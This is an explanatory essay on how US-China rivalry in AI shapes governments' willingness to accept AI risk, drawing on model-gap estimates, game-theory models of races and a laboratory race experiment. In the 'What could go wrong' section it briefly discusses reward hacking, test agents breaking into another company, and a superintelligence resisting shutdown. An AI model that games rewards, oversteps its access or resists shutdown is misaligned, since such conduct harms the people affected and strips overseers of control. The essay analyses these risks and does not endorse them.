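# How rivalry between the United States and China affects the willingness to accept AI risks

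## What are the AI race and the cost of restraint?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to build and use it, while officials in both countries warn of its dangers. Competition can make those warnings harder to heed. A government that believes a rival is close behind may see caution as dangerous, because the rival can catch up during the time spent on testing. Researchers, officials and company heads disagree about how strongly this pressure affects the two governments and whether yielding to it would be wise.

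One simple case contains most of the ideas. A developer has finished a powerful new AI system, and its government must decide whether to delay it for three months of testing. The government believes that the rival country is three months behind. If it orders the tests and the rival keeps working, the rival draws level on the day the tests end. If it skips the tests, it keeps its lead and puts into use a system whose faults nobody has looked for. (This assumes that the developer stands still while it tests. In practice it would go on building the next system, so a delay in release costs less than a delay in development.)

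The two countries in this case are in an *AI race*, a competition in which each side values being ahead of the other in AI, whether or not there is a finish line. The tests are a form of *restraint*, any choice that gives up speed or capability for safety, such as delay, testing, withholding a system, or keeping human approval and an off switch. The *cost of restraint* is what a state expects to lose to its rival by holding back, which can differ from what it would actually lose. If the rival is actually seven months behind, a country that tests for three months still leads by four, so a government that skipped the tests out of fear gave up safety unnecessarily.

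*Accepted risk* is the highest probability of disaster at which a decision-maker would still go ahead. In an invented example, a government might release a system with at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it had no rival, but accept up to 5% if it feared being overtaken. The difficulty of the choice depends on the *safety-performance trade-off*, which is how much speed or capability the government must give up for a given gain in safety. The choice is easy if two weeks of testing would catch nearly everything that three months would.

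Restraint also includes limits on what a system may do after its release. *Autonomy* is the range of actions that a system may take without a person approving each one. A *human in the loop* must start or approve an action, while a *human on the loop* watches the system act and can intervene. *Self-protection* is a system's permission or ability to keep itself running and avoid being captured or altered. A government in a hurry might loosen any of these limits, since waiting for a person to approve each step slows the system down, and an enemy could try to reach an off switch.

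### What the two countries compete over

People use the word "race" for at least three competitions. The first is to build the best models, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The second is over adoption, meaning how many firms, people and foreign countries use a nation's AI for their work. The third is for military advantage. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and objects in drone video, and Chinese military officials have said they want commercial AI to help narrow the gap with the most advanced forces.

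The same country need not lead in all three, or even by every measure of one. Chinese companies publish many of their models as "open weights", which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites Mozilla's figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Seven of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 were Chinese open models. But closed providers, whose models customers can only rent, took 96% of OpenRouter's revenue between May and September 2025.

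How much of a setback a three-month test causes also depends on the competition. In a contest for the best model, the delay could use up the whole lead. The setback would be much smaller in a contest over economic use, because firms take a long time to build even existing models into their work. In a military contest, it depends on how soon the armed forces could have fielded the new system without the test.

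Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks American debate lumps Chinese strengths together. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a "but China" bundle of arguments, in which any Chinese strength counts as a reason not to slow the best American models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers lack advanced chips rather than power. Talent is another example. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian's argument is persuasive about a pause of a few months, but over ten years, power stations and engineers could matter a good deal more.

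### What could go wrong

Haste carries three kinds of risk. In an accident, an AI system does harm because of a fault, but people can still switch it off and repair it. In an escalation, AI helps turn a crisis into a war. In a *loss of control*, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several routes to war. Automated forces leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might hand even nuclear launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet "dead hand" system did in part. Unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, so two states can each believe that they would win. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may also prefer to fight early. These pressures can produce a *security dilemma*,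 in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

Loss of control begins with a failure of *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a capable system can find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident of July 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI contained the agents, so the case was an accident, but a similar one would be much worse if the agents were harder to stop. They worry most about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Such a system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown whatever its aims were, because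 it could not achieve them once switched off. How likely this is remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

These harms fall on different people. An accident mostly hurts the country that hurried, a war hurts both sides, and if people lose control of a superintelligence, it hardly matters which side it belonged to. Rendall and colleagues also count being overtaken among the dangers of a race, since at most one side can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. In the three-month case, however, that danger is a reason to hurry, because the government fears that testing would let its rival overtake it.

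### From China's 2017 plan to late 2026

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build a domestic AI industry worth about $150 billion. In October 2022 the United States placed export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly targeting China. Under export controls, a company needs a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, and the government can refuse it. The reasoning is that training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so a country that cannot buy them will fall behind.

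US policy on chip exports to China has been inconsistent. The government tightened controls in April 2025, which cost the chipmaker Nvidia $5.5 billion, but that December President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% share of the sales. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that in August the administration was easing limits on some chips while drafting plans to make other countries choose a side. These decisions suggest that the administration has priorities besides preserving the US lead.

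The Chinese start-up DeepSeek changed how people saw the contest when it released its model R1 in January 2025. R1 cost less than similar American models and shook stock markets worldwide. More such models followed in 2026. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but slipped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, saw American AI policy at a crossroads. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. President Trump's summary that month was "WHOEVER WINS AI,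 WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

By late November the mood had changed again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres, many of them elsewhere in Asia, that rent chips to Chinese firms. It also reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, had allegedly postponed releases because it lacked computing power.

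### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI measure how long ago the best American models scored what the best Chinese model scores now. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and followed with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and related skills. Mozilla used data from the research non-profit METR on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* carried a Bloomberg Intelligence report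 in October that compared models' scores directly on a benchmark called LiveBench.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best US and Chinese models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, all skills | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | The same, cyber skills only | About 4 months |
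| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Best open model and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026, in The Straits Times | LiveBench scores | 3% of the score |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Forecast if curbs on distillation work | Up to 9 months |

The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Some give the gap as a difference in score, such as 3%, and others give it in months. Some compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with America. The choice of test matters even more. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, on school-competition mathematics and graduate science questions. On a test that involved rewriting a software tool in another programming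 language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview. CAISI has never published that test, so no developer could have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between two recent Anthropic models, but on the unpublished test it scored well below an older one.

Even a good index measures a single model imprecisely. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) a score of 145, with a margin of error that runs from about the level of DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) to just above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The tests behind an index can also change. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best open model was three points behind the leader in Mozilla's September report, and the best Chinese model was 18 points behind in late November. New American models explain part of the difference, but the firm had also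 changed its tests in between.

All these comparisons use publicly available models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this makes the Chinese companies look closer than they are, because Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. The gap inside the laboratories may therefore be wider than the table suggests. CAISI, which is part of the US government, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also have a stake in the results. Still, nearly every estimate in months falls between four and nine. With a lead of that size, the United States could run the three months of tests in the opening case and remain ahead, provided that its rival did not speed up or copy the new system in the meantime.

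### From a close rival to fewer human checks

Governments respond to how far ahead or behind they believe they are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the answer depends more on fear than on benchmarks. If so, a longer lead might not make anyone more willing to test AI systems.

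The argument that rivalry leads states to take more risks with AI, and in the end to free AI systems from human control, depends on four connected claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. The government believes that a rival is close. Officials may instead think their lead is safe, or may not see AI as a race at all.
2. That belief raises the perceived cost of restraint. It need not, if coming second would cost little or if the rival seems likely to hold back too.
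3. The higher cost raises accepted risk. A government can also see the cost and pay it, because it fears a disaster more than it fears losing the lead.
4. The extra risk takes the form of more autonomy and self-protection for AI systems. A government could instead release civilian models faster and leave every weapon under human approval. It could also allow one and forbid the other, for instance by letting drones pick targets while keeping the power to switch them off.

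A government may also loosen its controls for reasons unrelated to its rival. Companies want light rules because rules cost money, and an army has reason to want drones that fly themselves when facing any enemy that can jam radio links. Speeches about China are weak evidence that rivalry caused a decision, since an official who wants deregulation anyway has good reason to mention China. The evidence would be much stronger if the decision changed when beliefs about China changed and little else did.

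## How can rivalry lead a rational government to accept more AI risk?

A government may rationally take more risks with AI when a rival is close if it worries more about what it could lose by falling behind than about what it could lose in an AI disaster.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government can either race or hold back. On an invented scale, winning is worth 100 points (W), losing to the rival is worth 0 (L), and a catastrophe is worth −100 (C). If there is no catastrophe, racing has an 80% chance of winning (p) and holding back has a 40% chance (q). Holding back also carries a 2% risk of catastrophe (s), since careful developers make mistakes too and the rival may cause a disaster. How high can the risk of catastrophe from racing (r) go before the government would do better to hold back?

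1. Work out what racing is worth if there is no catastrophe. This is R = pW + (1 − p)L, or 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.
2. Work out what restraint is worth, including its own small risk. This is V = (1 − s)(qW + (1 − q)L) + sC, or 0.98 × 40 − 2 = 37.2.
3. Find the risk at which the two choices are equally good. Racing is worth (1 − r)R + rC once its risk counts, and this equals V when r = (R − V)/(R − C). Here that is 42.8/180, or about 24%.

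So this government would accept almost a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. The top of the fraction is what racing gains over restraint if all goes well, and the bottom is what a catastrophe would take away from a country that races. Different beliefs about the rival give very different answers:

| What the government believes | L | q | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing would be tolerable | 60 | 0.4 | 10% |
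| Losing is halfway between victory and catastrophe | 0 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Losing would be as bad as a catastrophe | −100 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Restraint costs no position in the race | 0 | 0.8 | 2% |

A government that thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe would still not accept a risk of catastrophe above 51%, because a catastrophe also destroys its chance of winning. At a risk of 51%, the government would win in 80% of the remaining 49% of cases by racing, or 39% of the time, and it would win just as often by showing restraint.

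If restraint would not weaken its competitive position, the government has no reason to accept more than the 2% risk it would face anyway. But a government that wrongly believes restraint would halve its chances accepts a 24% risk for no benefit.

The risk a government would accept also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If C were −1,000, a government that puts L at 0 would accept a risk of only about 6%. If C were still −100 but the government thought that even restraint carried a 15% risk of catastrophe, because its rival was racing carelessly, it would accept 34%. This is the reasoning behind the common argument that a country may as well build a dangerous system if its rival will build one anyway.

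L is perhaps the hardest value to settle. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues discuss think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, which would put L close to −100 for everyone else. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. A country that lost the race but could still deter an attack would have much less to fear.

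### Cutting safety to finish first

The illustration treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In a real race the rival makes the same calculation, so each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies this idea to teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

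A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. With an enmity of 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The first three rows of the table above have enmities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

The equilibrium is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, where s is now the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

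If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety at the gap between its capability and the runner-up's, divided by the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, and winning with that little safety is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds half the time and its success is worth 0.4 to the runner-up. So the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its safety that far. But if the gap shrank to 0.06 with the same enmity, the leader's safety would fall to 0.1, and it would cause a disaster nine times out of ten.

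When μ is 2, differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
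| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China. In the model, more enmity and more teams generally raise the risk. But adding teams can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 5% for two teams and 4% for five.

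The effect of information is more surprising. A team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it mostly doesn't. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones gamble, but a disaster is likely only if every team happens to be weak. When all the capabilities are public, two strong teams that are close together are enough to cause trouble, and that happens more often. (With low enmity and a low μ, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

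### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

In that model a closer rival always makes the leader less careful, but the result changes if states can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, each at one of three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up a level in each round. A state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

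When two states want to deploy the same modest system, a state at level 2 has a margin of safety because it knows more than it needs to, while a state at level 1 is working at the limit of its knowledge. In one setting that Stafford and colleagues examine, the chance of causing a disaster is 1% per attempt for the more advanced state and 11% for the less advanced state.

If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology works well, the laggard deploys it despite the risk, because it has a real chance of winning and hates the thought of losing. The overall risk would then fall if the laggard caught up, since it could compete more safely. If enmity is moderate or the inferior technology is nearly useless, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. If enmity is very low, neither side deploys anything until it has mastered the technology. A leader may also deploy early to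 win before a desperate laggard can cause a disaster that harms them both.

China's models are only months behind American ones, so it is clearly not hopelessly behind. If China sees an American victory as close to catastrophic, and if models a few months old are good enough to win with, then chip controls that widen the gap could make Chinese developers less careful. If it would find an American lead unpleasant but bearable, the same controls could lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues are wary of attempts to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes a race safer.

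Their other main result concerns the safety-performance trade-off. Making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous, because it can tempt states to use something they would otherwise have left alone. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, it can be rational for both states to wait if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. So research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would raise the overall risk. Further improvements would lower it again, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful version.

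Stafford and colleagues point out that armed forces have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial safety improvements might persuade governments to field them while large risks remain. But they also find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used their most powerful systems anyway. If the rivalry is as bitter as some American and Chinese officials suggest, that is a reason to continue safety research.

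When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, so real states that fail to coordinate on it could do worse than these results indicate.

### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore keeps the choice between safety and performance but lets the weaker state win some of the time. The stronger state wins more often when a number called *decisiveness* is higher. If one state's performance is 0.2 points ahead after subtracting what each gave up for safety, it wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20.

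A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's strength. States that learn they are far apart may compete less hard, while those that learn they are close may drop their precautions. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of strength is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

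Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and low when nobody is sure what will work. By that standard, a race to train the next, larger model is quite decisive, but a race to superintelligence may be less so, since nobody knows for certain how to build it. Published tests of Chinese models by CAISI and others also make the race partly public. The results could reassure American officials that their lead is safe, or alarm them if the next test shows it shrinking.

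Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to make one. In both cases, holding back would have been much less dangerous than it seemed.

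These cases make the theory plausible, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to test it. Building a thousand missiles is also a different mistake from building one badly, and the model is about the second.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension in which both states run tests during the race, and either can cause a disaster through carelessness, fits AI better. American and Chinese companies both release new models every few months, so the loser will have had plenty of chances to cause an accident. In the extended model, each state has less reason to be careful because its own precautions only partly protect it. If neither state knows its capability, the two share responsibility for the risk equally, and the enmity is 0.9, safety falls to 55% of its level in the basic model.

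### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses this game to study a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries choose, without knowing each other's choice, between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one will develop AGI, but the other also gains something from using it later.

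Both countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of hurrying. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND conclude that countries will have a reason to accelerate until they find ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

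*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated. When the game is played only once, they sabotage each other instead.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the comparison. In its model, each side gets 0 if both hold back. If either side builds superintelligence, people might lose control of it, and everyone would suffer. The table below applies this model to invented values of 100 for winning, −100 for losing and −900 for a catastrophe. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win.

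| What the two sides do | Worth to one side at a 5% risk | Worth to one side at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side races | 50 | −100 |
| Both race | −45 | −180 |
| Only the rival races | −140 | −260 |

At a 5% risk this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whether its rival holds back (50 rather than 0) or races (−45 rather than −140), so both race and each gets −45. At a 20% risk, a side prefers to hold back if it knows its rival will, but it still races if it expects its rival to race, because −180 is better than −260. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other.

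With these numbers the game changes at a risk of 10%. The general formula for that point is W/(W − C), which does not include L, the value of losing, because nobody loses the race if both sides stop. In the first illustration, L raised the accepted risk from 10% to 51% because restraint gave the rival a better chance of winning. Fear of losing can therefore make a government race against a rival that it does not trust, but it does not give the government a reason to break a pause that it knows the rival is keeping.

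Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the second situation a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. In a trust dilemma, verification can be enough to prevent an arms race because it shows each side that the other is holding back, even though it doesn't change what either stands to gain or lose. But verification can also expose military secrets, and a state might prefer an arms race to that risk.

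The game the two countries are playing thus depends partly on how much danger their leaders see. The essay's best evidence is that two company heads, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Those estimates would make the game a stag hunt if a catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But neither man decides for the US government, and under the same assumptions, a president who thinks the risk is 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma.

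### When human checks become the bottleneck

Most of these models treat safety as a single number, so they cannot show which precautions a hurried state would drop. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect that human checks would be among the first precautions dropped. The cost of having a machine do a task falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls slowly, because people have limited time and take years to train. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

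Some tasks fall into what Catalini and colleagues call a runaway risk zone, where automation is cheap but checking the work is too expensive. A company that deploys unchecked systems there keeps the profit, while others bear much of the possible harm. Human supervision also weakens over time, because companies automate the junior jobs in which future experts would have learned their trade, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

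Catalini and colleagues represent the strength of competition between states with a *rivalry coefficient*, ψ, and treat the resulting arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Much like a company, a state that waits for its human checkers bears all the disadvantages of the delay but shares the benefit of greater safety with everyone, including its rival. Those disadvantages grow as the rivalry gets stronger.

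Rivalry could lead a government to give an AI system more autonomy. Suppose a system proposes a thousand changes a day to a country's cyber defences, and staff can review only fifty. Without a serious rival, the country might apply only those fifty. If it believed that an enemy was applying all of its own changes unchecked, it might apply all thousand and have people review a sample afterwards. Those people would have moved from approving each change ("in the loop") to supervising the system ("on the loop"), without anyone deciding that their approval was unimportant. But the enemy could also gain from a bad change that nobody had reviewed, which is a reason for caution even during a race.

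### Where the assumptions are weakest

All these models assume that each side is a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that countries steer their companies' choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from safety. In practice, several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. If each of them counts as a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is higher than in a race between two governments, and some of it would remain even if China left the race. If the American government blamed only China for the pressure to take risks, it would overlook what it could do at home.

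Governments also contain people who want different things. President Trump's approval of H200 sales to China, for example, is hard to reconcile with a belief that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe. A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. One reader of the essay on the prisoner's dilemma pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a strong personal reason to hurry.

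A second doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the risks. In the models a state can choose a 30% chance of disaster, but no government can choose its level of AI risk so directly, and informed people disagree about the danger by far more than the difference between 10% and 24%. Leaders may also ignore the danger altogether. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero may seem to be accepting a lot of risk for the sake of the race, even though it would stop if it believed the warnings. Evidence about the danger could then change its behaviour even if the rivalry stayed just as intense.

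A government that doesn't know the risk also has a reason to find out. In the first illustration, with L at 0, suppose that the risk of racing is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. The average is 25%, just above the 24% that the government would accept, so it holds back and gets 37.2 points. Suppose also that a quick test could reveal the true risk without losing the government any ground. If the risk turned out to be 5%, the government would race and get 71 points. Otherwise it would still hold back. It would get 54.1 points on average, so the test is worth almost 17 points. Testing can therefore be valuable even to a government that badly wants to win, because a good result would show that the risk of racing is low enough to accept.

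Uncertainty about the rival has the opposite effect, since a government that fears a sudden Chinese breakthrough may feel that it has no time for the test. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines this pressure in a race to deploy AGI and finds that reliable monitoring could remove it, because a leader that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time would put safety first, as if it had no competitor. This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' finding that the risk is often lowest when the laggard has little chance of winning. In practice, however, monitoring would have to detect secret projects as well as known ones.

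The models also assume that governments respond to the risk. In a laboratory race, however, players reacted more to falling behind than to the size of the risk (Fernández Domingos and Han, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

The assumption that safety always means going slower may be the most misleading of all, though it sometimes does. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him. He knew that this made an unauthorised launch more likely, as Stafford and colleagues recount. Requiring his approval would have been safer but slower, and no design could have entirely removed the conflict between safety and speed.

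With AI, the two goals often go together. An army has little use for a drone that attacks the wrong target, and a company cannot sell an agent that deletes its customers' files. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to verify AI's work to become a main source of competitive advantage, because customers will pay for results they can trust. Such precautions belong in the last row of the first table, where a country loses no position by showing restraint and the accepted risk falls to 2%. The decision is harder for precautions that slow a country down without making its systems more useful, such as a long search for a hidden flaw that may not exist.

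## Do people accept more risk when a rival is close?

Americans become more willing to develop AI weapons when they hear that another country is developing them. But when pollsters ask about AI in general, most Americans want it to develop carefully, even if the question mentions China. These findings come from survey experiments and many polls, and a laboratory game adds some evidence about how people behave in a race. None of the polls asked how much risk people would accept, and hardly any of the participants will ever decide what a government does.

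### A race game for small stakes

The theory of AI races predicts that players will cut safety when a rival might overtake them. Fernández Domingos and Han had people play such a race online for small sums of money. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them. Each player ran a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps.

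The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players couldn't predict which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If the opponent played Safe, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a Safe move earned 1. If the opponent played Unsafe, an Unsafe move earned 2 points and a Safe move earned 0.6.

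At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

A nine-round race at the 90% maximum shows why players are tempted to choose Unsafe. If both stay Safe, each earns 9 points from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one player makes a single Unsafe move while the other stays Safe, that player wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average. But if both play Unsafe throughout, they tie, and each has a 90% chance of losing everything and earns less than 7 points on average.

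From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Players who had preferred riskier options when choosing among six gambles did not play Unsafe more often than the others. These results contradicted the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data, which were that players would choose Unsafe less often at the higher maximum risk and that their taste for risk would help to predict their moves.

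The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, only eight percentage points more than players in the 60% group, whose maximum risk was six times as high. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages is clear.) Even this difference may have other causes, because the groups played at different times and differed in their make-up. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, although nationality did not significantly predict how people played.

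The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. Researchers found this in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, after their own predictions had failed. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce such a strong link). For a player whose own last move was Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, which is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 65%. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

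The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe if both sides had just played Safe (p = 0.048). That link is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first-round move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was linked to a slightly higher chance of playing Unsafe again.

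The rules also offer a simpler explanation than fear. A player who finishes behind keeps all the points from the rounds and cannot suffer a setback. Someone who expects to lose can therefore collect the extra points for Unsafe moves without risk, however they feel about losing.

The game differs most from a race to build powerful AI in that one player's setback does not harm the other, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would hurt both countries. The risk of a shared catastrophe might make players more careful, because copying a reckless opponent would add to a danger they already faced. It might also make them less careful, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' extended model. The game cannot show which would happen.

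Every participant also played against a rival. To test whether competition makes people take more risks, researchers would need some participants to play alone or against an opponent who started far behind. The stakes were low, with a maximum bonus of £5, and the players were strangers on a website with no history of hostility. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that recklessness can spread from one competitor to another, but much weaker evidence that a close rival causes it in the first place.

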